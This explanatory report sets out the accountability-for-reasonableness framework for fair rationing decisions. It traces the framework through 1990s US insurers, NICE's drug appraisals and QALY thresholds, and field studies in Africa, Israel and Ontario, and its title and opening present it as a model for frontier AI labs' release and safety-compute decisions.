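# Accountability for reasonableness as a standard for frontier AI labs' release and safety spending decisions

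## What is accountability for reasonableness, and what problem was it made to solve?

Accountability for reasonableness is a standard of fair procedure for decisions that deny some people something they need. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, devised it in the 1990s for American health insurers, which had to refuse to pay for some treatments. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face two similar decisions. The first is when to release a model. A lab can tie this decision to a release threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model. The second is how much safety compute to provide, meaning the share of its computing power that the lab devotes to safety research and testing. People outside the company bear much of the risk of both decisions, and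 they disagree about how much risk is worth running. Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* proposed using the framework in 2019 for another dispute in computing, over which mathematical definition of fairness an algorithm should satisfy when it cannot satisfy them all.

### The insurers' problem

By the mid-1990s many Americans got their health care through managed care organisations, insurers that hold down costs by controlling which treatments they pay for. When a new drug or procedure appeared, the insurer had to decide whether to cover it. Sabin later called managed care a private-sector solution to the public problem of limits on care, in a society that pretended the problem did not exist. Daniels observed in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000) that patients and doctors often believed insurers considered only their own finances.

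Better management would not have ended the refusals. In *Last Chance Therapies*, Fleck (2002) gave the example of a fully implantable artificial heart, then in early clinical testing. About 350,000 Americans a year might have benefited from one, which would have added about $52 billion a year to national health spending of just over $1.3 trillion. Other treatments with large potential demand were arriving at the same time. Fleck had some sympathy for the view that insurers should cut waste before they refuse anyone, but he noted that the care some people consider wasteful is often a patient's chance of staying alive.

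Daniels and Sabin separated two questions that a refused patient is likely to run together. The question of legitimacy is why an insurance company should have the moral authority to make decisions that others have reason to accept even when they disagree. The question of fairness is when a patient or a doctor has sufficient reason to accept a particular refusal as fair. Neither legitimacy nor fairness guarantees the other, since a public agency with a clear mandate can treat a patient unfairly, and a company with no good claim to authority can happen to set a fair limit.

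One answer to the question of legitimacy was what Daniels and Sabin (1998), in *The Ethics of Accountability in Managed Care Reform*, called market accountability. If plans inform buyers about their performance and options, a customer who picks a plan has in theory consented to its limits. Daniels and Sabin thought consumer choice was too limited to establish that consent. Members often had no real alternative to their plan, and few people choosing a plan can know which disease they will one day need it for.

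Moral theory was the obvious place to look for a standard of fairness, and Daniels already had a theory. He held that health care matters specially because health protects the range of opportunities open to a person, so a just society gives everyone access to care regardless of ability to pay. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* explains, this theory rules out arbitrary exclusions of whole kinds of care, such as mental health care. It does not tell an insurer whether to buy one new drug or another. *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism* (Badano, 2017) describes principles of opportunity as too abstract to settle conflicts between the considerations that an insurer has to weigh, so a wide range of answers look equally just.

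Daniels writes in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status* that three of these conflicts have no agreed solution. One is how much priority the sickest patients should get when the same money would do more good for people who are less sick. Another is when small benefits to many people should outweigh a large benefit to a few. Oregon faced the second question in 1990, when a state commission ranked treatments by cost and benefit and placed tooth capping above appendectomy. An appendectomy cost about $4,000, so the same money could cap many teeth, with a greater total benefit than one operation.

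Another problem is how to choose between the best outcome and a fair chance. Daniels imagined two women, Alice and Betty, who will each die within a week without a heart transplant, but only one heart is available. Alice would live two years with it and Betty twenty. If only results matter, Betty should get the heart, but Alice can ask why she should give up her only chance of survival because someone else stands to gain more. She wants a lottery. The philosopher Dan Brock suggested a weighted one that would give Alice a one-in-ten chance. That takes both women's reasons into account, though nobody has shown that one in ten is the correct weight.

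When teachers and researchers informally polled students and health professionals on how much to favour the sickest, very few took either extreme. The rest differed considerably over how much total benefit they would sacrifice to help the sickest, and they could defend their answers. Daniels suspected that the answers depended on people's wider moral outlooks. If so, more argument about hypothetical cases would not lead them to agree.

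Economists did have a method that always yields an answer. Cost-effectiveness analysis divides the cost of a treatment by the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it produces, where one QALY equals a year of life in full health, and favours treatments with a low cost per QALY. It resolves all three conflicts by giving no extra weight to the sickest, adding up benefits of any size, and always favouring the best total outcome. A thousand people who gain one QALY each count for as much as fifty people who gain twenty each. Daniels rejected the assumption that a gain to one person always makes up for a loss to another, and wanted decision-makers to treat the calculation as one input among several. He also doubted that researchers could fix the method by surveying the public and building the average answer into the formula. Such surveys in Norway had found systematic differences between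 groups, some of them along party lines, and an average would hide that disagreement.

### From principles to a fair process

Some countries with universal health care first tried to settle these disputes by appointing national commissions to write principles. The principles were too general and unclear to use. Daniels concluded that people would find it easier to agree on a fair process than on principles. He and Sabin had set out such a process in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), and they made it the central idea of their book *Setting Limits Fairly*.

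Accountability for reasonableness is based on a form of procedural justice that Daniels took from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls sorted procedures by whether there is a standard for the right result apart from the procedure. A criminal trial has such a standard, because the court should convict the guilty and nobody else, and even a well-run trial can fail to meet it. Gambling has no such standard, so whatever distribution of money results from fair bets is fair. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. For Daniels, a refusal to pay for a treatment is likewise fair when it results from a fair process, because no principle picks out a better answer.

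The match with Rawls's idea is loose in one respect. Daniels claimed only that nobody has solved the rationing problems and that the public is unlikely to accept a solution in the foreseeable future, not that the problems are unsolvable. If a correct answer exists, a fair process can miss it, just as a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in a second article called *Accountability for reasonableness*, also held that general requirements of justice constrain the decisions regardless of the process, so a plan may not discriminate however carefully it deliberates. The bioethicist Rid calls this "constrained pure procedural justice". Philosophers still dispute whether a procedure can secure justice even with such constraints.

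A majority vote is also a procedure, and a much simpler one, but Daniels thought it inadequate by itself because it only counts preferences. That is a good way to choose one flavour of ice cream for a large group, since the people who wanted vanilla lose only a little pleasure. Someone who loses a vote about medical care may believe that the majority is doing wrong, and may have lost to people whose reasons had nothing to do with medical need. Daniels's remedy was to restrict the reasons, before anyone votes, to those that both sides recognise as relevant. The losers can then see that the majority took their kind of reason seriously, even though it weighed the reasons differently.

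### The four conditions

Daniels and Sabin turned this into four conditions that a decision-maker must meet:

- Publicity condition: decisions and the reasons for them must be publicly accessible.
- Relevance condition: the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people accept as relevant to the decision. For an insurer, the decision is how to meet the varied needs of its members with limited resources.
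- Appeals condition (also called revision and appeals): there must be a way to challenge a decision and to revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement condition: voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the other three conditions are met.

Publicity gives members who cannot easily leave a plan some way of knowing why they face its restrictions. Daniels put the principle bluntly: "There must be no secrets where justice is involved." Published reasons also build up a record, which Daniels compared to case law because outsiders can use it to judge whether a plan's decisions are consistent over time. Suppose a plan says it is paying for an expensive drug because the patients have no other treatment. Later patients with no other treatment can cite that decision, and the plan must then either follow it or explain what is different. The plan can work out its principles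 case by case instead of writing them down in advance, provided that it does so in public.

The relevance condition depends on the idea of fair-minded people. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* (Kapiriri and Martin, 2006) describes them as people who seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Members of a health plan share the goal of meeting their different needs from a limited common pool of money, and a reason is relevant if it bears on that goal. Reasons that rest on religious faith do not qualify, since members of other faiths have no cause to accept them. Members need not agree on the result. Two members may both accept that severity of illness and cost matter but rank them differently and reach opposite conclusions, and neither can then call the other's position unreasonable. *The ethical canary* summarises the objections of critics,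 who find the condition too indeterminate to exclude much.

Appeals allow affected people to raise facts and arguments that the decision-makers overlooked. Daniels had some evidence that revision helps. In a study of two committees that dealt with new medical technologies, one for cancer and one for heart disease, decisions became more sensitive to differences between patients as members revised them. He still wanted a separate route for patients. Having someone on the committee to speak for them was not always enough, since the heart committee's one lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three.

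An insurer can bind itself to the other conditions, or a government can bind it. Daniels and Sabin let the form of enforcement depend on the institution. Some enforcement is necessary because a company free to ignore the other conditions could publish its reasons only when they reflected well on it.

All four conditions rest on a claim about democracy. Daniels wanted to make each insurer's private answer to the problem of limits part of a larger public debate. Once insurers publish their reasons, legislators, journalists and patients' groups can argue about real cases and learn what limits involve, and the public can eventually change the rules under which insurers operate. This is much of the framework's case for legitimacy, since a private body may decide for now because its reasons remain open to a public that can overrule it. Whether the debate does improve in this way is an empirical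 question, and Daniels called for research on whether fair procedures are feasible and achieve legitimacy in practice. Public agencies also took up the framework, including NICE, which decides which treatments England's health service must fund.

### A worked example: bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

In *Last Chance Therapies and Managed Care* (1998), Daniels and Sabin tested their ideas on a bitter dispute of the time. High-dose chemotherapy damages the bone marrow and exposes the patient to serious infection, which limits how much a doctor can safely give. In the late 1980s, oncologists began to offer women with breast cancer a way around this limit. They collected some of each woman's bone marrow or stem cells, gave her doses many times higher than usual, then returned the cells so her marrow could recover. Ordinary chemotherapy could not cure women whose cancer had spread, and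 many of them saw the transplant as their last chance.

Many insurers refused to pay, saying there was no persuasive evidence that the treatment worked. The evidence was indeed weak. Richard Rettig, co-author of a book on the episode, described the early studies as small, confined to single hospitals and mostly without adequate control groups in an interview with Oncology NEWS International, *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle*. Newspapers reported that desperate women were losing a life-saving treatment for financial reasons. Lawsuits followed, and governments ordered insurers to cover the procedure.

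The first condition, publicity, addresses refusals given without a clear rationale. According to Wolf, in *Breast Cancer Patients Versus Their Insurers*, insurers variously called the treatment "experimental", "investigational", "not medically necessary" or "not medically accepted". A patient could not tell from these labels what evidence the insurer had looked at or what evidence would change its mind. Hoff reported in *BMT Denial and Punishment* that the insurer Health Net refused a transplant as experimental although its policy listed bone marrow transplants as a covered service. An internal study had found that three out of four comparable health plans provided the treatment, and the plan's own oncologist recommended it. Health Net argued that the treatment would not work on cancer so advanced, and several hospitals had turned the patient down for the same reason. If Health Net had been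 required to publish its rationale before any particular woman applied, it would have had to set out that argument and reconcile it with the wording of its policy.

The argument itself would probably have passed the relevance condition. A woman with breast cancer wants a treatment that works, so evidence that it may not work is relevant by her own standards. She may still weigh it differently from her insurer, since a small and unproven chance is worth more to someone with no other. Cost is harder to justify as a reason for refusal. Insurers told the public that they had to ration money and protect members from wasteful or harmful treatment, and fair-minded members can accept both purposes. But Daniels pointed out that American plans seldom specified where the money they saved would go, and it could go to uses unrelated to medicine. A patient has good reason to accept a refusal that pays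 for someone else's more effective treatment, but much less reason to accept one that pays for a larger dividend.

The condition applies equally to reasons for approving treatment. Rettig noted that the patients were typically middle-aged and married with children, and that their stories aroused great sympathy. If a plan reverses a denial because one patient's story reached the newspapers, its reason is one that an equally sick patient with a less appealing story could not accept.

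The women took their appeals to court. Lerner and Robertson (2006), in *When There Are No Randomized Controlled Trials*, describe how judges throughout the 1990s had to decide such cases without the kind of study that could have answered the medical question. A lawsuit could get one woman her treatment, but it was a poor way to revise a policy as evidence came in, and it favoured patients with the time and money to sue. Meanwhile, some health plans were developing their own ways of handling last-chance treatments, and Daniels and Sabin regarded several of these methods as promising examples of fair procedure.

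Regulators enforced an outcome by requiring insurers to cover the transplant, which left insurers as free as before to refuse the next treatment without explanation. Easy access also slowed the research, because few women would enter a trial that might randomly assign them to ordinary chemotherapy when their oncologist was offering the transplant as their best hope. Under the enforcement condition, regulators would instead have required each plan to publish its reasons and hear appeals. A plan might then have offered to pay for the transplant within a trial and promised to reconsider coverage when the results arrived.

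By the end of the 1990s, four randomised trials had found no benefit from high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow or stem cell transplant over standard chemotherapy for breast cancer. Two others had reported a benefit, but auditors found both fraudulent. By then some 30,000 women had undergone the procedure. *Litigating the Science of Breast Cancer Treatment* (Jacobson, Rettig and Aubry, 2007) put the spending at about $3 billion. Cochrane's *High dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow or stem cell transplantation* later pooled six trials in women whose cancer had spread. Treatment killed 15 of the 437 women in the high-dose groups and 2 of the 413 in the conventional groups, and overall survival at three and five years did not differ statistically significantly between them.

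The insurers who refused had been right about the evidence, but it did them little good because the public could not distinguish a refusal based on evidence from one based on money. A fair process might not have spared the 30,000 women, though. Oncologists had endorsed the treatment long before anyone tested it properly, and a fair-minded panel that listened to them in 1990 might well have voted to pay. The trials did not settle every question of value either. The Cochrane review also found that women on the high-dose treatment went longer before their cancer recurred, although only one of the trials had followed all its patients for five years. The reviewers recommended against the transplant outside clinical trials, but a patient who cared most about time free of the disease could accept every figure in the review and still disagree with that recommendation.

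## How does NICE decide which treatments are worth paying for?

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes the kind of decision for all of England that American insurers made plan by plan. Taxpayers fund the National Health Service (NHS) and its budget is fixed, so money for a new drug has to come out of other care. NICE's staff run each appraisal, but an independent committee decides what to recommend. The committee draws its members from the NHS, universities, life sciences companies and regulation, and includes lay people who understand how patients and the public see health care. NICE (2022) describes the procedure in a public manual, which it updated in March 2026. Nearly every step of the procedure serves at least one of Daniels and Sabin's four conditions, although NICE does not organize the manual around them.

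### One drug's appraisal

Eribulin is a chemotherapy drug, made by Eisai, for breast cancer that is locally advanced or has spread. In 2016 NICE recommended it, at a discounted price, for patients whose cancer had progressed after at least two earlier courses of chemotherapy. In a second appraisal, NICE considered whether the NHS should also pay for it after only one course, and in March 2018 decided it should not. *Eribulin for Treating Locally Advanced or Metastatic Breast Cancer After One Chemotherapy* (Fleeman, Bagust and colleagues, 2019) describes this second appraisal and was written by the academics who checked Eisai's evidence.

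An appraisal starts with the scope, a document that defines the question. It specifies the patients, the treatments the new drug would replace, and the outcomes and costs to be considered. For eribulin, the existing treatments were two older drugs, capecitabine and vinorelbine. NICE publishes a draft scope and normally gives the company, patient groups and professional bodies 28 days to comment. The scope helps meet the relevance condition because it settles which benefits and costs can be reasons for or against a drug before the committee sees any estimate of them. Consulting on the draft openly helps meet the publicity condition.

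Next, the company submits its trial results and an economic model, which projects the costs and health of patients on each treatment. Eisai relied on a subgroup analysis, done after the trial, of 392 of the 1,102 patients. These patients survived for 16.1 months on eribulin and 13.5 months on capecitabine. Eisai used the model to calculate an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (the drug's added cost divided by the QALYs it adds) of £36,244. NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold, the most it will normally accept for one additional QALY, was then £20,000 to £30,000. NICE later publishes the submission with confidential material removed, so this step also serves publicity.

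An independent academic group then reviews the submission. A University of Liverpool team reviewed the one for eribulin and found that Eisai had credited the drug with delaying the cancer's progression by about half a month, although the trial had found no statistically significant difference in progression. The team also found errors in how Eisai had costed the drugs. Its ten revisions to the model together added £46,499 to the ratio, more than doubling it. This check also serves the relevance condition, because other people have little reason to accept a decision based on a company's estimate of its own product's value until someone without a stake in the product has tested that estimate.

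The committee first meets in a session that the public and the press can usually watch, where members question the company and the academics and hear from clinicians and patients. It then meets in private to discuss confidential information and agree its recommendation, normally by consensus. The open session and the published minutes help meet the publicity condition, and the patients and lay members help meet the relevance condition by raising considerations that specialists may overlook. In the eribulin case, the committee accepted nine of the Liverpool team's ten changes. For the tenth, the score for patients' quality of life, it chose a value midway between the company's and the academics'.

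When a committee intends to refuse or restrict a drug, NICE normally publishes a draft and invites comments for 28 days on whether the committee has considered all the evidence and interpreted it reasonably. This helps meet the appeals condition, since people can challenge the decision while the committee can still easily change it. Eisai submitted a modified model that adopted the midway score but kept its assumption about progression and a cap on treatment length. The committee found no evidence for either, and concluded that the most plausible ratio was £69,843.

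NICE then issues a final draft, which certain organisations can appeal against, before publishing the final guidance. With it, NICE publishes the academics' report, the comments it received and its replies, and an explanation for lay readers. A woman refused eribulin can find out which of the company's assumptions were rejected and how much each side thought the drug was worth, whereas women refused bone marrow transplants in the 1990s were often told only that the treatment was "experimental". Publicity is limited, though, because most companies offer the NHS a discount, usually a confidential one. The public can often read the reasoning about value for money but not find out the price.

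If the committee recommends a drug, regulations require the NHS to fund it, normally within three months. NHS England can ask for more time if the drug is likely to cost more than £40 million in any of its first three years. The NHS may still pay for a drug that NICE has turned down (McPhail and Bubela, 2023, *Should Canada adopt managed access agreements in Canada for expensive drugs*). The duty to fund gives NICE's recommendations force, but it only partly meets the enforcement condition because it binds the NHS rather than NICE. The pressure on NICE itself comes from the courts and the regulations that govern it.

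*Routing Decisions and Outcomes of NICE Technology Appraisals* reports a median of 52 weeks between the invitation to take part in a standard appraisal and published guidance. The slowest took 94 weeks.

### The arithmetic of a QALY

Suppose that a new drug costs £18,000 more per patient than current treatment and adds 0.6 QALYs. That gain could be about seven months of life in full health, or twice as long at half of full health. The ratio is:

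£18,000 ÷ 0.6 = £30,000 per QALY

The ratio gives the price of the health gained, but it does not show whether patients as a whole are better off. For that NICE uses net health benefit, which is the QALYs gained minus the added cost divided by the threshold. The threshold range has been £25,000 to £35,000 since April 2026, so NICE works out the result at both ends:

At £25,000: 0.6 − (£18,000 ÷ £25,000) = 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12 QALYs

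At £35,000: 0.6 − (£18,000 ÷ £35,000) = 0.6 − 0.51 = about +0.09 QALYs

The amount subtracted is the opportunity cost, the health that other patients lose because the money can't be spent on their care. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, the £18,000 spent on the drug for each person would have produced 0.72 QALYs elsewhere. Giving the drug to 1,000 people would gain them 600 QALYs, but other patients would lose 720. If a QALY elsewhere costs £35,000, other patients would lose only about 514, and the drug is worth buying.

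This gives NICE a better answer to patients who are refused a treatment than American insurers had. NICE can reply that funding any treatment it recommends takes money from care elsewhere in the health service, so a refusal protects other patients. It usually cannot identify those patients, who might be waiting for a scan or a hip operation, and no committee hears their case.

The argument depends on the threshold being close to what the NHS pays for a QALY at the margin. NICE accepts that it lacks complete information on the costs and benefits of everything the NHS might cut, and gives this as its reason for using a range. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York tried to measure this amount directly. They examined how local health authorities' spending on different diseases related to deaths from those diseases, then converted the result into QALYs. Their central estimate,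 published in 2015, was about £13,000 per QALY. Critics replied that the data on deaths were much better than the data on quality of life, so the conversion relied heavily on assumptions.

If the York estimate of £13,000 per QALY is roughly correct, the £18,000 drug gains 0.6 QALYs but displaces almost 1.4, and many drugs that pass NICE's test reduce the nation's health. The rise in the threshold doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because ministers, who gained the power to set the threshold in 2026, wanted to support the pharmaceutical industry. NICE (2025) expected the higher range to let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines each year. By the York estimate, each of those will probably do more harm to other patients than good to the people who receive it.

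### Departures from the ratio

NICE has no fixed cost above which a committee must refuse a drug. Below £25,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the committee normally recommends the drug unless members doubt the cost-effectiveness estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must explain how it took account of uncertainty, benefits that the QALY leaves out and effects on health inequalities. Above £35,000, the higher the cost per QALY, the stronger the case for the drug must be. A separate programme for very rare diseases uses £100,000 instead.

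The clearest departure is for severity. Committees start by assuming that every QALY counts equally, but they can give extra weight to the QALYs of people who are very ill. To judge severity, a committee compares the health that patients can expect on current treatment with the health that other people of the same age and sex can expect. If patients can expect 2 more QALYs and the comparison group can expect 15, the patients lose 13 QALYs, or 87% of their future health. For a loss of at least 12 QALYs or 85%, the committee multiplies the QALYs gained from treatment by 1.2. For a loss of at least 18 QALYs or 95%, it multiplies them by 1.7.

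For these patients, the 0.6 QALYs from the £18,000 drug count as 0.72. The ratio falls from £30,000 to £25,000 per QALY, and the net benefit at the lower threshold rises from −0.12 QALYs to zero. At the highest weight, the ratio would be about £17,600. Other patients still lose 0.72 QALYs so that these patients can gain 0.6, because the weight changes only how the gain is counted. NICE tells committees to look at the net benefit with and without the weight so that they can see this loss. It holds that there is an ethical case for accepting the loss when the patients who gain are sick enough.

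NICE has chosen and published two weights that set how much priority the sickest get, but it has not found a principle that settles what those weights should be. This makes committees more consistent and gives critics specific numbers to challenge. Reasonable people could defend higher or lower weights, and *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* questions whether NICE's values are coherent.

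Committees are also normally more cautious when the evidence for a treatment is weak, even if its cost-effectiveness ratio is low, and they want to be surer of a drug that will cost the NHS a lot. They can accept weaker evidence where good trials are hard to run, as with rare diseases and treatments for children.

*A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked for these patterns in 171 NICE decisions made between 2020 and mid-2025. Drugs whose trials had a low risk of bias were significantly more likely to get a positive recommendation than those whose trials had a high risk. Drugs with a ratio above £30,000 were more likely to be refused, but this association fell just short of statistical significance. This is only weak evidence that the ratio matters less than the quality of the trials, because NICE refused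 just 16 of the drugs, too few to separate the causes well, and because a company can cut its price during an appraisal until the ratio is acceptable.

### Recommendations and managed access

A committee can recommend a drug for everyone covered by its licence, or only for a group in which the benefit justifies the cost. It can also refuse the drug, recommend it for a trial period under managed access, or limit it to research, in which case the NHS has no duty to pay for it. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), from the drug industry's trade association, gives the results of 111 appraisals since 2022. NICE fully recommended 79 drugs, restricted 17 to certain patients, put 5 into managed access and refused 9. One appraisal ended without a decision.

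On these figures, NICE recommended 91% of the drugs in some form, the same rate NICE reports. This does not mean that almost every new drug reaches patients, because NICE makes no recommendation when a company declines to submit evidence. *Routing Decisions and Outcomes* counts 27 terminated or withdrawn appraisals among 139 published between October 2023 and April 2025.

Managed access is for medicines that may well be good value but whose evidence is too uncertain for the committee to say so. The NHS pays for the drug from a dedicated fund, at a temporary price, while the company collects more data. A committee can offer this only if the drug has a plausible chance of being cost-effective at the agreed price, new evidence could resolve the uncertainty, and someone can collect that evidence within five years without overburdening the NHS. The company signs an agreement that lists the uncertainties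 and the data that will address them. When the managed access period ends, NICE appraises the drug again. If NICE rejects it, new patients cannot get it through the NHS.

England has also paid for promising drugs without such conditions. Between 2010 and 2015, its Cancer Drugs Fund spent £1.3 billion on treatments that had failed to gain NICE's approval. McPhail and Bubela cite a review that found evidence of longer survival for only a third of them, with a median gain of about three months. The reviewers concluded that the fund had not delivered meaningful value to patients or society. A new fund replaced it in 2016 and requires each drug to have a data collection agreement and a date for reappraisal.

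Managed access goes further than the appeals condition requires, because it makes revision part of the original decision. The company and the patients know in advance what could change the committee's mind. Unlike with an ordinary refusal, though, the NHS may pay for a drug for several years, find that it doesn't work, and then have to tell new patients that they cannot have it.

### Appeals and the courts

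Under NICE's *Guide to the technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeal process* (2023), only consultees can appeal against a final draft. Consultees are the bodies and experts that NICE formally consults, including the company, national patient groups, professional bodies, NHS England and the health department. A patient who took no part in the appraisal cannot appeal and has to persuade a patient group to do so. Appellants have 15 working days to appeal. Since June 2025, anyone challenging a positive recommendation must also give notice within the first five.

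An appellant can argue that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable in the light of the evidence. NICE interprets these grounds narrowly. Unfairness means a fault in the procedure, such as ignoring relevant data, not the denial of a treatment to patients. A recommendation is unreasonable only if it is plainly wrong or illogical. One of NICE's non-executive directors first removes any points that fall outside the grounds. A panel of five, four of them independent of NICE, then decides the rest without rehearing the evidence. If the panel upholds a point, the guidance normally returns to the committee, which can reach the same conclusion for better reasons.

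The appeal alone meets only part of the appeals condition, because the panel looks only for mistakes in the decision already made. New arguments belong in the consultation on the draft. NICE considers new evidence in a separate review process and updates published guidance if the facts have changed enough to affect the recommendation.

Few organisations appeal against NICE's decisions. NICE's *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals* counts appeals against 30 final drafts between March 2019 and March 2024, when NICE published 416 pieces of guidance. NICE had refused the drug in 23 of the 30 cases.

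In two studies, appellants who reached an appeal panel succeeded more than half the time. *A Review of the Outcomes of NICE Health Technology Appraisal Appeals* (Illingworth, Ruane and Tallentire, 2020) found that panels had upheld 21 of 36 appeals, or 58%. *The Second Coming of the Nice Appeal Process* (Carr and Macaulay, 2021) found a lower rate, 38% of 39 appeals, mostly because it included appeals that NICE had screened out, that appellants had cancelled or that were still under way. Without those, its rate is about 62%. Both teams worked for consultancies and published only short conference abstracts.

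A successful appeal does not guarantee that NICE will recommend the drug. Of the 21 successful appeals that Illingworth and colleagues followed, 11 had led to a completed reappraisal, and 6 of those ended in a recommendation. Appeals can therefore change outcomes, but we can't tell from these figures how often committees make mistakes, because an organisation is most likely to appeal when it thinks it has a strong case.

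Some appeals challenge which reasons NICE takes into account, as well as its procedure. NICE refused the Alzheimer's drugs donanemab and lecanemab because it judged their benefits too small for a cost five to six times above its usual limit. The manufacturers, Eli Lilly and Eisai, appealed successfully. According to Newswav's *NHS watchdog to review evidence on two pioneering Alzheimer's drugs*, NICE must now reconsider, among other things, the effect on carers' quality of life. *NICE Appeal Panel Decisions and Reasoning on Carer Health-Related Quality of Life* identifies five appeal decisions since 2016 that dealt with arguments about carers, and panels dismissed those arguments in only one. A carer's health is clearly relevant to a decision about dementia, but the committee is reconsidering it only because the manufacturers appealed.

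An appellant who loses can apply to the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether NICE acted lawfully and fairly, not whether the drug is worth the money. HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal upholds regulatory judgment in technical field* (2020) describes a case about Kuvan, a drug for the metabolic disorder phenylketonuria. NICE had chosen to assess Kuvan under the standard procedure, which had a limit of £30,000 per QALY, rather than the procedure for very rare diseases, which had a limit of £100,000. This made a recommendation much less likely, but the judges left the choice of procedure to NICE.

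NICE and the NHS sometimes lose in court. In 2008 Eisai won a case over NICE's refusal to release a working copy of an economic model. McPhail and Bubela describe a later case in which the Court of Appeal found it unlawful and irrational to exclude a particular patient from treatment with nusinersen, a drug available under managed access.

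## Has the framework worked where health systems have tried it?

Researchers in Africa, Israel and Canada have mostly studied whether health services meet the framework's four conditions. They report much less about its effects on decisions and trust, and almost nothing about its effects on health. These outcomes need not occur together. A health service can meet the conditions and still make the same decisions as before, change its decisions without winning anyone's trust, or win trust without making anyone healthier.

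### Meeting the conditions

The most ambitious attempt was REACT (Response to Accountable Priority Setting for Trust in Health Systems), a five-year, EU-funded project that began in 2006. It applied the framework in three mainly rural districts, Mbarali in Tanzania, Malindi in Kenya and Kapiri Mposhi in Zambia. *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems* (Byskov, Marchal and colleagues, 2014) gives the overall results. None of the districts met the framework's four conditions at the start. In each, a team of three or four senior health managers and one or two researchers compared local decision-making with the conditions and tried to close the gaps. REACT paid for meetings but gave the districts no other money. In mid-2010 the researchers interviewed 54 people, mostly managers and officials, and checked what they heard against minutes and observation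 reports.

Progress depended heavily on who was in charge. Kapiri Mposhi had the same health director throughout, who immediately saw how the framework could be useful, and managers there revived local health committees that had stopped meeting. Malindi went through post-election unrest, a split in the health ministry and three transfers of its chief medical officer. After each transfer, the district waited two or three months for a replacement. Little changed there outside the hospital, whose director adopted the conditions on personal initiative. Mbarali introduced the conditions one at a time.

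All three districts told the public more than before. Mbarali's managers translated their priorities into Kiswahili and posted them in clinics and village offices. *Implementing accountability for reasonableness framework at district level in Tanzania* (Maluka, Kamuzora and colleagues, 2011) reproduces part of a notice. It lists planned activities, such as buying two dental forceps or running monthly outreach clinics, with the budget and funding source for each, but does not explain why the district chose them. Byskov and colleagues found that no district systematically gave the reasons and criteria behind its decisions. Villagers who don't know what the district turned down to buy the forceps have little basis for challenging the choice.

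Appeals did worse in Mbarali. Managers invited comments on the published priorities, but by some accounts only one of ten health facilities received any. Maluka and colleagues heard two explanations for the low response during their realist evaluation, a kind of study that examines what helps or hinders a programme in its particular setting. Managers thought people did not know they had a right to comment. Hospital workers said they were afraid to comment in writing because their superiors could recognise their handwriting. In Kapiri Mposhi, health centre staff and community representatives began to appeal, and managers sometimes revised their decisions.

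There was little enforcement in practice. Tanzanian law makes a local health board responsible for approving the district's plan, but one member said the plans had never come to the board for approval. The board seldom met because it lacked money, and many members did not know their role. In all three districts, the managers ended up enforcing the conditions on themselves.

Israel has a longer record. Every year a public committee recommends which new drugs and technologies the country's four health plans must cover, within a budget too small to fund most of the applications. Assor and Greenberg (*Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees*, 2022) broke the four conditions into 15 requirements and judged whether the committee met each one in 1999, 2010 and 2019. The table shows how many requirements received each verdict.

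| Condition | Requirements | 1999 | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | 4 | None met | 1 met, 1 partly | 2 met, 1 partly |
| Relevance | 4 | 2 met | 2 met, 1 partly | 2 met, 1 partly |
| Appeals | 4 | None met | None met | 1 partly |
| Enforcement | 3 | 1 partly | 2 partly | 2 partly |

Most of the improvement was in publicity. After years of media accusations about vested interests, the committee let health journalists into its sessions and began publishing transcripts. These are due within 60 days of its recommendations but typically appear after three to seven months, and they do not name the speakers. The subcommittee that estimates patient numbers and costs still works in secret, although its figures largely determine what the budget can cover.

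The committee did worst on the appeals condition. An applicant can ask it to reconsider a technology's ranking halfway through the process, but nobody can appeal the final recommendations, and applicants can only apply again the next year. A Health Council that includes patient representatives is supposed to confirm the recommendations, but in practice it approves them without meeting. When patients went to court for seats on the committee itself, the judges refused because the Council already represented them. Greenberg had taken part in two short-lived efforts to reform the committee and so was not rating it as an outsider, but most of the failures recorded are easy to verify.

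Reeleder, Martin and colleagues (2005), in *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say*, surveyed the chief executives of all 160 Ontario hospitals by post in 2001 and received 86 replies. On a five-point scale of how well their hospital met each condition, 75% of executives chose one of the top two scores for relevance, about 56% for publicity and for appeals, and only 39.5% for enforcement. Overall, 61% rated their priority setting as fair, and executives of larger hospitals tended to give lower marks. Nobody checked the answers with staff or patients, and executives have an interest in thinking well of their own hospitals, so the percentages are probably too high. The low mark for enforcement is more believable, because an executive who wanted to look good had no reason to single it out.

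Enforcement has the worst record across these places, even though appeals came last in Israel. Ontario's executives rated it lowest, the African districts left it to the people it was meant to restrain, and Israel's health ministry has broken some of the committee's rules without consequence. The comparison is rough, since each group of researchers measured the conditions differently. But the pattern makes sense, because appeals and enforcement give some of managers' authority to others, while publishing a list or inviting more people to a meeting does not.

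### Changing decisions

Mbarali provides the best evidence that the process changed what a health service did. In 2008 its managers planned to invite representatives of women, young people, the elderly, disabled people and people living with HIV to help set priorities, but they dropped the idea. Some thought lay people did not understand the district's diseases, and the managers also said they lacked the authority to invite representatives and the money to pay for their attendance. They visited twelve villages instead and were surprised by how much they learned. Villagers told them about rude staff, dirty clinics and drugs that did not work. The researchers kept pressing for representatives, and six joined the planning for 2011/12.

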